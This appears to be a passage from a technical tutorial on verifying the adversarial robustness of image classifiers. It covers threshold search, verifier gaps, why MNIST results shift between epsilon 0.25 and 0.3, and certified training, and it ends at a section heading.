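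Testing the worked network only at epsilons of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives proofs of robustness at the first two and a counterexample at 0.3, which may be reported as "fails at 0.3". A grid with steps of 0.05 gives the same answer, with the last proof at 0.25. Any network with a threshold above 0.25 and up to 0.30 would get that report. One with a threshold of 0.301 would "fail at 0.35", though it is barely more robust than one at 0.299. Over a whole test set, the coarse grid produces a spike of failures at 0.3 that may reflect the spacing rather than the network. With steps of 0.002, as in the experiments below, the worked network has a proof at 0.279 and a counterexample at 0.281.

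### When a query stays undecided

Suppose the verifier times out at epsilon = 0.275, the midpoint of the interval from 0.25 to 0.30. The interval stays the same, and retrying the midpoint is not useful unless the time limit changes, so the next step is to try values on either side of it. A proof at 0.2625 and a counterexample at 0.2875 would narrow the interval to [0.2625, 0.2875]. The record should then list 0.2625 as verified, 0.275 as undecided, and 0.2875 as falsified.

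If the search counted the timeout as a failure, it would set u to 0.275, and its final interval would exclude the true threshold of 0.28. If it counted the timeout as a success, it would set l to 0.275, which happens to be a correct lower bound here but has not been proved.

Some searches lower the upper end after every query that doesn't produce a proof, which is fine if the result is called a certified radius. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) starts with an interval from 0 to 0.01, raises the lower end when verification succeeds, lowers the upper end otherwise, and returns the lower end. On the worked network, the same search would settle at about 0.187 with CROWN's linear bounds and at 0.14 with interval bounds, but the network doesn't fail at either value.

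By contrast, *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) lowers the upper end of the search range when the verifier finds a violation. The search was meant to choose a suitable ε between 0 and 16/255 for each test image, and it also considered how many cases branch-and-bound needed. Problems chosen this way can be much harder than queries at an arbitrary ε, so a tool's success rate on them is weak evidence of its general success rate.

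### Reusing work between queries

The queries in a search differ only in ε, so a verifier can save time by reusing some results from earlier queries. If no counterexample in a larger ball has a certain combination of on/off states, none in a smaller ball does either, but the reverse may not hold. Elsaleh and colleagues therefore pass these ruled-out combinations, called learned conflicts, from a query at a larger ε to later ones at smaller ε.

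In the worked network at ε = 0.30, a solver can learn that no counterexample has both units off, and this rule still holds at 0.2875 and 0.275. A rule learned at a smaller ε may fail at a larger one. At 0.25, no counterexample has the first unit off, but at 0.30 the point (0.79, 0.2) is a counterexample with z1 = −0.01 and a margin of −0.03. Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on radius searches and two other tasks, where it made verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

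*Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* reuses parts of a mixed-integer solver's search, such as its tree of cases, when ε changes. These parts remain valid when ε shrinks, though they may be looser than necessary. When ε grows, the solver may have to reopen cases it had closed. Warmstarting saved time in most tests and settled some queries that had timed out from a fresh start. The tests used an open-source solver that supports warmstarting but is not among the fastest, so the savings could differ in a leading verifier.

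### Running several queries at once

Ordinary bisection needs the result of each query to choose the next ε, so one slow query delays the whole search. In k-binary search, Bosman and colleagues run k queries in parallel at values of ε that divide the interval into k + 1 equal parts. For the worked network with k = 2 and an interval from 0.25 to 0.30, the first two queries would be at about 0.267 and 0.283.

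If the first answer also settles the other query, the search cancels that query. Otherwise, the unfinished query keeps running, and the search starts another at the midpoint of the new interval.

The experiment compared five values of k on 12 MNIST networks, using up to 100 training images for each. The table gives averages per image and network.

| Queries at once | Queries started | Processor time | Elapsed time |
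|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 2.8 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 2 | 11.8 | 3.5 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 4 | 18.3 | 5.4 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 8 | 28.5 | 7.6 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 16 | 22.5 | 4.3 hours | 1.6 hours |

The search found the same thresholds at all five settings. Running two queries at once took 31% less elapsed time than running one, but used 25% more processor time. Running eight was fastest, but the search cancelled nearly half the queries it started. The search was slower with 16 than with eight, probably because each query had less memory.

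The comparison with k = 1 is imperfect. Bosman and colleagues report in their appendix that 39% of the queries at k = 1 ran out of memory, compared with 1% at k = 2. In theory, k = 1 needs at most 8 queries to search 200 values and k = 2 needs at most 11, if no more than one query goes unanswered. Both averages exceeded these limits, and one image at k = 1 took 74 queries.

### The thresholds of twelve MNIST networks

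The main experiment, published in 2025, used k = 2 on the same 12 networks. All were fully connected ReLU networks from earlier verification research, with ordinary training. The inputs were the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. Excluding the images that each network misclassified left 2,301 network-image pairs. The search covered 200 values of ε in ℓ∞, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, with a limit of one processor hour per query. The whole search took about 8,100 processor hours.

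The threshold for each network-image pair is the largest ε at which the verifier proved robustness. For 61 pairs (2.7%), a timeout or other error left a gap of more than one grid step between the threshold and the smallest ε known to fail. On test images, the average threshold ranged from 0.027 for the least robust network to 0.068 for the most robust. An ordinary network of this kind is therefore normally far past its threshold at ε = 0.25 or 0.30.

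The distribution of thresholds gives the robust accuracy at every ε at once. Among the correctly classified images, it is the share whose threshold is at least ε. Two of the networks, called net and relu_4_1024, show why one value of ε is not enough to compare networks. These are their robust accuracies on training images, leaving out misclassified ones:

| Network | ε = 0.012 | ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
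| net | 100% | 49% |
| relu_4_1024 | 93% | 66% |

At an epsilon of 0.012, a common choice in earlier papers, net is more robust than relu_4_1024, but at 0.04 it is less robust. The ranking changes because relu_4_1024 has a few very fragile images, while its typical image can withstand a larger change than net's. If misclassified images count as failures, the ranking is the same at both values.

For 11 of the 12 networks, the thresholds were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the threshold follows a bell curve. This means many thresholds are small, with a long tail of larger ones. Bosman and colleagues suggest that researchers could therefore estimate a network's robustness from a modest number of images. They also found no significant difference between thresholds on training and test images.

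The evidence for a log-normal distribution is weaker than it sounds, because the test they used can reject a distribution but cannot confirm one. When they repeated the analysis with 400 images for five of the networks, the test no longer supported a log-normal fit. They attribute this to the test being too strict with large samples, especially when the thresholds are limited to values on a grid. A simpler explanation is that the larger sample revealed small departures from a log-normal distribution, which would still be a useful approximation. Most of the networks they trained on adversarial examples did not fit a log-normal distribution even with about 100 images.

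A threshold also depends on both the image and the network. Across pairs of networks, the rank correlation between thresholds for the same images averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 would mean the same ranking for every network. An image that is fragile for one network is often fragile for another, but the second network's thresholds still need to be measured.

Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, propose a single number for comparing networks. Instead of fixing ε and measuring the share of robust inputs, they fix the share and measure ε. If the tolerated share of failures is 5%, the result is the largest ε at which 95% of correctly classified inputs are robust. (They call this the robustness margin, but it is a value of ε, not a difference between scores.)

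This number comes with a confidence interval, which shows whether the sample is large enough. In the experiments, reliably identifying the more robust of two networks took about 200 images, or about 100 assuming a log-normal distribution. That assumption is riskier for networks trained to be robust, since it often fails for them.

Fixing the share of images allowed to fail, instead of ε, still requires a choice, and that choice can change which network ranks as more robust. At a tolerance of 5%, net ranks higher, because all its training images are robust at ε = 0.012, while 7% of relu_4_1024's are not. At 50%, relu_4_1024 ranks higher. However, a tolerance for failures is easier to relate to an application than a distance in pixel space, and safety engineers are used to setting one.

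### How wide the verification gap gets

If every query gets an answer, the verification gap between the largest ε verified and the smallest ε falsified is one grid step. In practice the gap is often much wider, because timeouts are most common near ε*, the threshold at which the network fails.

Robustness is hard to decide on either side of ε*. Just below it, the minimum margin is barely positive, so a proof needs almost exact bounds. In the worked network, a lower bound on the margin can be too low by almost 0.06 at ε = 0.25 and still prove robustness, but at ε = 0.279 it has to be accurate to within 0.002. Just above ε*, counterexamples exist but may occupy a tiny part of the ball, so an attack can miss them, and the verifier then has to search through the cases.

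Bosman and colleagues measured the gap for MNIST networks trained in different ways. The first three rows below are fully connected networks. The others are convolutional networks, for which they used α,β-CROWN and ordinary bisection, with an hour of elapsed time per query. The third column gives the share of test images with at least one unresolved query inside the gap. The smallest possible gap is 0.002.

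| Network | Training | Images with unresolved queries | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| nn | Ordinary | 4.9% | 0.002 |
| relu_4_1024 | Ordinary | 19.4% | 0.003 |
| relu_4_1024 | PGD at 0.3 | 31.2% | 0.003 |
| convSmall | Ordinary | 76.3% | 0.012 |
| convSmall | To tighten bounds | 73.2% | 0.006 |
| convMedG | Ordinary | 78% | 0.016 |
| convMedG | PGD at 0.1 | 98.9% | 0.053 |
| convMedG | PGD at 0.3 | 100% | 0.036 |

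Training on adversarial examples raises the threshold but also makes it harder to locate. On the network nn, timeouts rose from 3 with ordinary training to 209 with FGSM training and 178 with PGD training. One likely reason is that queries near a larger threshold cover a larger ball, where more units are unstable.

The last row matters most for the difference between 0.25 and 0.30. For this network, every test image had unresolved queries around its threshold, and the average gap of 0.036 is almost three-quarters of the distance from 0.25 to 0.30. The largest verified ε averaged 0.288 on test images. Adding the average gap puts the smallest falsified ε at about 0.324 on average, so for many images a query at 0.30 probably falls in the range that the verifier could not settle. (The next section takes up why thresholds on MNIST gather near 0.3.)

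The estimated ε at which this network stops being robust is about 0.29 from proofs alone and 0.32 from counterexamples alone. An attack at a fixed ε gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Under PGD, the same network still classified 95.9% of test images correctly at ε = 0.2 and 93.0% at ε = 0.3.

The search can fail on colour images. For a fully connected CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, no query succeeded for 62% of the test images. Leaving such images out would bias the average, because the remaining images may be the easiest to verify. It is safer to plot the thresholds as two curves, one from the largest verified values and one from the smallest falsified values. The true distribution for the plotted images lies between them. An image with no proof can count as zero in the first curve, and one with no counterexample can count as the largest possible ε in the second.

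### What to report with a threshold

The verdict on a single image can depend on the tool. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2024) compares a relaxation with a mixed-integer solver on a CIFAR-10 network whose weights take only two or three values. Each query had a one-hour limit. On image 1, the relaxation found a proof in about 20 minutes and the solver timed out. On image 8, the relaxation returned "unknown" after almost half an hour, but the solver found a counterexample in under two seconds. Neither tool decided image 20, where the relaxation returned "unknown" and the solver timed out.

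The results are listed for each image, so a reader can combine those from the two tools and see that image 1 is verified, image 8 is falsified and image 20 remains open. A reader could not do this with only an overall percentage for each tool.

A reported threshold should come with enough detail for someone else to repeat the search and tell which limits came from the network and which from the tool. The right-hand column gives these details for the worked network.

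| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Network | The two-input network, with exact weights |
| Input set | One input, (0.5, 0.5), correctly classified |
| Norm | ℓ∞ |
| Input scale | Original units, no normalisation, no clipping |
| Grid or precision | Bisection between 0.25 and 0.30, stopping below a width of 0.01 |
| Attack | PGD with ten random starts |
| Verifier | Branch-and-bound on neurons with linear bounds |
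| Time limit | 60 seconds per query |
| Verdicts | Verified at 0.25 and 0.275; falsified at 0.28125, 0.2875 and 0.30; none undecided |
| Result | ε* is between 0.275 and 0.28125 |

The binary network's inputs range from −1 to 1, so a given ε is half as large relative to the input range as it would be on a scale from 0 to 1. The network entry should identify the exact weights, because a retrained copy can have different thresholds.

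For a test set, the report should give the three verdict counts at each ε, along with the number of misclassified inputs. Suppose a network misclassifies 4 of 100 images, and at ε = 0.30 the verifier returns 61 verified, 20 falsified and 15 undecided for the rest. The certified accuracy is 61%, and the true robust accuracy is between 61% and 76%. If the report gave only 61%, a reader could not tell whether the other 39 images had counterexamples or the verifier had run out of time.

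Deng and colleagues verified 2,799 of the 3,189 queries left after their attack, or 87.8%. This is the verifier's success rate on those queries, not the certified accuracy of the networks. Their ε is a whole number of pixels, so a proof at three pixels and a counterexample at four locate the threshold exactly, without the need to choose a precision.

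## Why results on MNIST change between epsilon 0.25 and 0.3

Results on MNIST often change near an ε of 0.3 because many researchers train their networks to withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of up to that size. Such training rewards robustness only up to 0.3, so these networks tend to start failing near that value. But certified accuracy can fall by more than the network's true robustness, because verifiers also become less precise as ε grows.

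### Where the two values came from

The value 0.25 dates from 2014, when *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* used it to test the one-step FGSM attack on MNIST. A simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images, and a deeper network misclassified 89.4%. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017) later justified such a value as small enough to escape human notice but large enough to cause errors. It is doubtful that people would miss the change on MNIST, since 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, which is easy to see on a black background.

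The value 0.3 became standard through adversarial training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used PGD to alter each batch of training images, then adjusted the weights to reduce the loss on them. On MNIST, the attack took 40 steps of size 0.01 inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3. At that radius, FGSM cut the accuracy of a network of the same design, trained without these attacks, from 99.2% to 6.4%. The adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of unaltered test images correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts.

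Mądry and colleagues released the network and invited others to attack it, which probably helped make 0.3 the usual test value. But *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) lists 0.1 as the typical value for MNIST.

### A sharp drop just above 0.3

Mądry and colleagues also attacked their network at other values of ε. Its accuracy was at least as good at smaller values and fell sharply soon after 0.3. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, measured the drop on the public version of the network. They ran four kinds of attack, some with up to 100 random starts, on the first 1,000 test images. The table shows the share of images the network still classified correctly. DeepFool, an older attack, runs quickly but often misses the closest counterexamples.

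| ε | Strongest attack | PGD, one start | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 93.7% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| 0.25 | 91.1% | 93.1% | 94.7% |
| 0.3 | 87.2% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| 0.325 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 92.5% |
| 0.35 | 11.7% | 32.1% | 89.8% |

Accuracy under attack fell by only 39 images in 1,000 between epsilon 0.25 and 0.3, then by another 755 between 0.3 and 0.35. The steep part of the curve therefore lies above 0.3, at least as measured by these attacks, though DeepFool alone would barely show the drop. If a verifier certified most of this network's images at 0.25 and few at 0.3, the most likely explanation would be that the verifier had lost precision.

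Networks trained differently lose accuracy at different values of ε. When Croce and Hein attacked an ordinary network of the same design, its accuracy fell from 74.6% at ε = 0.05 to 2.4% at 0.11. The accuracy of a third network, trained on ℓ2 adversarial examples, fell from 72.0% at 0.15 to 0.8% at 0.25.

### How the network absorbs changes up to 0.3

Mądry and colleagues inspected the weights to see what adversarial training had changed. The first layer has 32 filters, but the trained network used only three of them, and each of the three had a single nonzero weight. Such a filter looks at one pixel at a time and computes

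ReLU(αx − β)

for a pixel value x. If α is positive, this equals α·ReLU(x − t) with t = β/α, so the output is zero for every pixel value up to t. An attacker can raise a black pixel by as much as t without affecting the rest of the network. More generally, a pixel of value v is safe from any change of size ε as long as v + ε ≤ t. (The appendix gives the condition as v < β − ε, which matches this when α = 1.)

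One threshold protects dark pixels but not bright ones. With t = 0.3, lowering a white pixel from 1 to 0.7 reduces ReLU(x − 0.3) from 0.7 to 0.4. The network has three copies of the image with different thresholds, however, and a later layer can subtract one copy from another. For example,

h(x) = ReLU(x − 0.3) − ReLU(x − 0.7)

is 0 for every x up to 0.3 and 0.4 for every x from 0.7 upwards. These thresholds are only an illustration, not the network's actual values, but they give a curve with the right general shape:

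| ε | h for a black pixel raised by ε | h for a white pixel lowered by ε | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Up to an epsilon of 0.3, the attack has no effect on fully black or fully white pixels. Above 0.3, a small part of the perturbation to each black pixel gets through, and an ℓ∞ attack can perturb all of them at once. If 0.05 gets through at each of 600 black pixels, the total is 30, which equals the total signal from 75 white pixels. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply well before epsilon reaches 0.5, where black and white pixels become indistinguishable.

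The evidence that these filters cause the drop is suggestive but incomplete. Two adversarially trained networks with different random starting weights developed them, and the ordinary network did not. But when Mądry and colleagues built the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD made it misclassify every test image. The adversarially trained networks also differed in other ways, including a sparser second layer and a stronger bias against predicting some digits.

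The filters help explain the network's weakness to ℓ2 perturbations. A threshold doesn't protect against large changes to a few pixels, and an ℓ2 budget of 2 is enough to change 16 pixels by 0.5 each. Mądry and colleagues had reported good accuracy under PGD at ℓ2 distances up to 4.5. Croce and Hein found that at a distance of 2, PGD with 100 starts left 57.8% of images correctly classified, while their own attack left 0.2%. They attribute PGD's failure to gradient masking, where the gradient gives an attack little useful information. This is consistent with the filters, whose output is constant for pixels below the threshold and so has zero gradient there.

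### Limits that apply to every classifier

Better training can move the drop to a larger ε, but not past 0.5. At ε = 0.5, every ball contains the same grey image (see the first section), so only images of the class the network assigns to it can be robust. The most common digit makes up about 11% of the MNIST test set, so robust accuracy at 0.5 can be at most about 11%.

Mądry and colleagues used the grey image to question an earlier result by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, who had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with FGSM. The true robust accuracy at that ε must be far below 70%.

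The same reasoning gives a limit for any two images x and y of different classes. If they are a distance D apart, their midpoint (x + y)/2 is within D/2 of both. The classifier's label for the midpoint is wrong for at least one of them, so

min(ε*(x), ε*(y)) ≤ D/2

The midpoint of two valid images is also a valid image, so clipping does not change this limit. The argument works in any norm.

Yang and colleagues measured these distances in ℓ∞. The closest two MNIST training images of different digits are 0.737 apart, so some pixel differs by 188 grey levels. No classifier can be robust on both images at an epsilon above about 0.37. The closest test and training images of different digits are 0.812 apart, so the limit for that pair is about 0.41.

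Neither limit explains a failure at 0.25 or 0.3. A classifier that assigns each input to the class of its nearest training image is robust on all the training images at both values. After a change of size ε, a training image is at most ε from its own class and at least 0.737 − ε from any other, so it keeps its label whenever ε is below 0.3685. Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this for any data whose classes are at least 2r apart. However, the proof assumes that the locations of the classes are known. A nearest-image classifier can still misclassify a new digit that isn't close to any training image of its class.

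Standard adversarial training works until ε is close to these limits, then fails. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) retrained Mądry and colleagues' network at values of ε from 0.1 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1, and found that training failed above 0.3. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) found that the training loss stopped falling above about 0.35, and proposed a different way to initialise the weights for larger values. The two results are consistent, because the 2017 paper tested no values between 0.3 and 0.4. They also suggest that 0.3 lasted as a convention partly because it was about the largest round number at which standard training worked.

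### Separating the network's failures from the verifier's

Certified accuracy drops between two values of ε because some inputs are no longer robust and others are still robust but the verifier can no longer certify them. The worked network shows each cause separately. The semidefinite verifier's answer changes from "verified" to "undecided" between 0.20 and 0.25, although the network is robust at both values. A complete verifier's answer changes from "verified" to "falsified" between 0.25 and 0.30 because the network fails at 0.28.

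For a set of inputs, let C be the certified accuracy, A the attacked accuracy and R the true robust accuracy. At every ε, C ≤ R ≤ A. When ε rises from ε₁ to ε₂, the true drop therefore satisfies

C(ε₁) − A(ε₂) ≤ R(ε₁) − R(ε₂) ≤ A(ε₁) − C(ε₂)

Any further drop in C is due to the verifier. This calculation needs results for the same network and the same inputs at both values of ε.

### One network at four values of epsilon

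*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, February 2026) provides such results for two MNIST networks, each with one hidden layer of 500 units. Its method first runs a fast linear-programming verifier, then tries a slow semidefinite one on the images the first one fails to certify. An image counts as certified if either verifier succeeds.

The table covers Grad-NN, a network whose training limited the size of its gradients. The last column is the share of images on which PGD failed.

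| ε | Linear | Semidefinite | Combined | Upper limit from PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 42% | 88% | 88% | 90% |
| 0.15 | 14% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.20 | 14% | 66% | 68% | 72% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 22% | 36% | 42% |

At epsilon 0.15, the share of inputs that the semidefinite verifier certifies equals the PGD upper limit, so the true robust accuracy is 84%. From 0.20 to 0.25, the share it certifies falls by 44 points. The combined verification results and the PGD limit put the true robust accuracy between 68% and 72% at 0.20, and between 36% and 42% at 0.25. True robust accuracy therefore falls by at least 68 − 42 = 26 points and at most 72 − 36 = 36. The other 8 to 18 points of the 44-point fall come from a wider gap between the true robust accuracy and the share that the semidefinite verifier certifies.

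These figures warrant caution. The paper's introduction gives the upper limit at 0.25 as 48%, but the 58% success rate for PGD in its detailed results implies the 42% used here. Every figure is also a multiple of 2%, which suggests a sample of about 50 images, so a difference of 6 points may be only three images.

The linear results are the bigger problem. At 0.25 the linear verifier certified 14% of images, the semidefinite one 22%, and the two combined exactly 36%, so the semidefinite verifier must have failed to certify every image that the much looser linear one certified. Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues attribute this to the semidefinite solver, which often failed to converge. However, *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) describes Grad-NN in the same way and reports that linear programming certified only 12.3% of images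 at 0.1 and none at 0.12. If that is right for the same weights, the 14% at 0.25 must be wrong. Without the linear results, at least 66 − 42 = 24 of the 44 points still come from the network, but the verifier's share could be zero.

The second network, LP-NN, has the same architecture, but its training used linear-programming bounds. At 0.25 the linear verifier certified 78% of images and PGD succeeded on the other 22%, which leaves nothing undecided. From 0.10 to 0.25 LP-NN lost between 4 and 10 points of true robust accuracy, while Grad-NN lost at least 46. (The semidefinite results for LP-NN are identical to those for Grad-NN, even in running time, and are probably a copying error. The figures for LP-NN used here don't depend on them.)

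Running time is a poor measure of difficulty in these tests. The semidefinite verifier averaged 329 minutes per image at ε = 0.10 but 156 at ε = 0.25. The average fell because more images fail against one of the nine rival digits at the larger ε, and the verifier stops at the first failure.

### Networks trained at 0.3 and tested at 0.2 and 0.3

Maleki, Sadig and colleagues also tested convolutional networks with a new relaxation, published in October 2026. It replaces the single large matrix condition of a semidefinite relaxation with many small ones. For two neuron values a and b, it introduces variables A, B and C for a², b² and ab, and requires C² ≤ AB. True products satisfy this condition, so the bound remains valid. In these tests, the method applied the condition to at most 32 products per hidden layer. On Grad-NN at ε = 0.1, a similar version certified 52.3% of images, taking about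 19 seconds per image, while the semidefinite verifier certified 86.2%, taking about five and a half hours per image.

The table shows four MNIST networks trained at ε = 0.3 to be easy to certify. All the results use the same 300 images. The last column is calculated with the formula above.

| Training method | Certified at 0.2 | Attacked at 0.2 | Certified at 0.3 | Attacked at 0.3 | True drop, in points |
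|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 83.3% | 86.0% | 71.7% | 78.3% | 5.0 to 14.3 |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.3% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 85.7% | 2.7 to 6.7 |
| DeepPoly | 88.0% | 90.3% | 82.3% | 85.7% | 2.3 to 8.0 |
| Dual-WK | 61.7% | 62.7% | 51.0% | 51.3% | 10.3 to 11.7 |

Accuracy does not collapse by epsilon 0.3 for any of the four networks. The Dual-WK network's certified accuracy fell by 10.7 points, and at least 10.3 of those points are a real loss of robustness. The IBP network's loss is harder to judge because its certified accuracy fell by 11.7 points but its attacked accuracy fell by only 7.7, and the number of images with neither a proof nor a counterexample rose from 8 to 20.

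α,β-CROWN certified between 0 and 2.7 points less than the new relaxation on these networks. Those differences come entirely from the verifiers, since the networks, images and ε were the same. They don't show that the new relaxation is stronger in general, because α,β-CROWN had a limit of 120 seconds per query and an older GPU with 12 GB of memory.

Networks trained by the same methods at ε = 0.1 lose most of their robustness far below 0.25. For the CROWN-IBP network, the relaxation certified 94.3% of images at 0.1 and 8.0% at 0.15, while the share still classified correctly under PGD fell from 94.7% to 32.0%. At least 62 of the 86 points lost in certified accuracy therefore reflect a real loss of robustness in the network. Results for the DeepPoly network were almost identical, and α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on both networks at 0.15. As with Mądry and colleagues' network, the drop occurred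 slightly above the ε used in training.

For each method, the networks trained at 0.1 and 0.3 have exactly the same accuracy on unaltered images. This is unlikely for separate training runs and casts some doubt on these results too, though the calculations here do not use those accuracies.

### When the attack or the time limit is the problem

The formula for the true drop uses attacked accuracy as an upper limit on robust accuracy, and that limit can be loose. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, measured the gap for networks with binary activations and weights of −1, 0 or 1. Verifying such a network is a purely logical problem, and their solver settled each query in a fraction of a second. For their larger MNIST network at ε = 0.3, PGD left 87.9% of test images correctly classified, but the exact robust accuracy was 77.6%, so the attack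 missed counterexamples for about one image in ten. PGD may be unusually weak on these networks because their activations have no useful gradient and it has to use an approximation.

Jia and Rinard compared their results with earlier ones for ordinary ReLU networks of the same architecture, where verification was limited to 120 seconds per image. The larger ReLU network trained for epsilon 0.1 had a certified accuracy of 95.6% at that epsilon, with no timeouts. The one trained for 0.3 had a certified accuracy of only 59.6% at 0.3, but another 24.1% of its images timed out, so its true robust accuracy was between 59.6% and 83.7%. Up to 24 points of the 36-point difference in certified accuracy may therefore reflect only the time limit.

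### Conventions of one dataset

The values 0.25 and 0.3 are conventions specific to testing MNIST networks. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so they can change a lot without turning from one into the other. Other image collections leave less room for such changes. For four datasets, the table gives the typical ε that Yang and colleagues list and half the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes. The last two rows leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images.

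| Dataset | Typical ε | Half the smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.09 |

On the last three datasets, no classifier could be robust at 0.25 on every training image. Even on MNIST, 0.25 and 0.3 are of little use for assessing networks with ordinary training, because Bosman and colleagues typically measured far lower thresholds for such networks.

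## Training a network so that it certifies at a larger epsilon

If a query at the required epsilon is undecided, a stronger verifier or a longer time limit may be enough to prove robustness. If the query is falsified, the network has to change. Retraining can help in both cases because it can raise ε* and make the network easier to verify. Certificates for the old weights don't apply to the new ones.

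A network can be hard to attack and still be almost impossible to verify. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares two MNIST networks with the same architecture, one trained adversarially and the other with interval bounds, both for ε = 0.3. Under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained network classified 93.8% of test images correctly, and the interval-trained network classified 94.6% correctly. α,β-CROWN certified 94.0% of images for the interval-trained network, but it could not verify any of the first ten images for the adversarially trained one within 1,000 seconds per image.

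### Two training objectives

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which for an input x′ with correct class c is

L(x′) = ln(1 + Σ_{j≠c} exp(f_j(x′) − f_c(x′)))

It approaches zero as the correct class's score pulls ahead of the others. For robustness, the loss should be low everywhere in the perturbation ball, so the ideal objective is to minimise the average over the training images of

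max_{x′ in B_ε(x)} L(x′)

Computing this maximum exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training replaces it with the loss at x_adv, the point that an attack finds:

minimise the average of L(x_adv)

Certified training replaces it with an upper bound. If b_j is a proven lower bound on f_c − f_j over the ball, the objective is to

minimise the average of ln(1 + Σ_{j≠c} exp(−b_j))

The true worst-case loss lies between the adversarial loss and the certified loss. For the worked network at ε = 0.25, the minimum margin is 0.06, so the worst-case loss is ln(1 + e^−0.06), or about 0.66. The interval bound of −0.44 on the margin gives a certified loss of 0.94. An attack that gets stuck at the centre, where the margin is 0.56, gives an adversarial loss of only 0.45. With two classes, a certified loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) proves that the network is robust at that training image, but a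 low adversarial loss does not.

### Interval training step by step

Gowal and colleagues made certified training practical with interval bounds. For each batch of training images, the procedure is:

1. Compute an interval for every neuron over the ball around each image.
2. Build a worst-case list of scores, in which the correct class gets its lower limit and every other class its upper limit.
3. Compute the cross-entropy of that list.
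4. Mix it with the ordinary loss, as κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × worst-case loss.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the mixture.

On MNIST, training took 60,000 steps. The first 2,000 used only the ordinary loss (κ = 1). Over the next 10,000, ε rose steadily from zero to its target while κ fell to 0.5 or 0, whichever worked better. When Gowal and colleagues used the full ε from the start, no network exceeded 11.35% accuracy, the score from predicting "1" for every test image.

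The gradual increase is necessary because the intervals in an untrained network are very wide. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* that, with a standard random initialisation, a layer whose units each have n inputs multiplies the average interval width by √n/4, which is about 45 for n = 32,768. They chose smaller starting weights that make this factor exactly 1. With two other changes, this cut training on CIFAR-10 to 160 passes over the data, compared with 2,000 for an earlier method.

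The schedule can also depend on certified accuracy. *BernBRS* (2026), which trains networks with polynomial activations, multiplies ε by 1.25 after each pass if certified accuracy is at least 80%, and by 0.8 otherwise. It measures that accuracy on test images, so the test set influences the training.

Interval training is slower than ordinary training but faster than adversarial training or training with linear relaxations. For a small MNIST network in 2018, one pass over the data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with interval training, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training, and two minutes with a method based on linear relaxations.

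### What interval training does to a network

A variant of the worked network shows how training can tighten a bound. Let a weight s control how much the second input matters:

z1 = (x1 − 0.5) + s(x2 − 0.5)

z2 = (x1 − 0.5) − s(x2 − 0.5)

The margin is still 0.56 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2), and s = 1 gives the original network. For any s from 0 to 1, the minimum margin around (0.5, 0.5) is 0.56 − 2ε, so the true threshold stays at 0.28. The interval bound is 0.56 − 2(1 + s)ε and the linear bound is 0.56 − (2 + s)ε.

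| s | Intervals certify up to | Linear bounds certify up to | True threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.187 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.187 | 0.224 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.233 | 0.255 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Interval training lowers s, because that raises the interval bound. Adversarial training with a perfect attack does not favor any value of s, because the worst-case loss at this input does not depend on s. At s = 0 the certificate is as large as possible, but the network no longer uses its second input, which will reduce accuracy if that input carries information about the class.

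Interval training changes real networks in a similar way. Gowal and colleagues found that it leaves the first layer's filters mostly empty, and concluded that it strongly limits what a network can represent. Shi and colleagues found that interval training switches many ReLUs off for every input in the ball. Such a unit has an output interval of zero width, which tightens the bound, but it contributes nothing to the classification.

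### Why a loose bound can train better than a tight one

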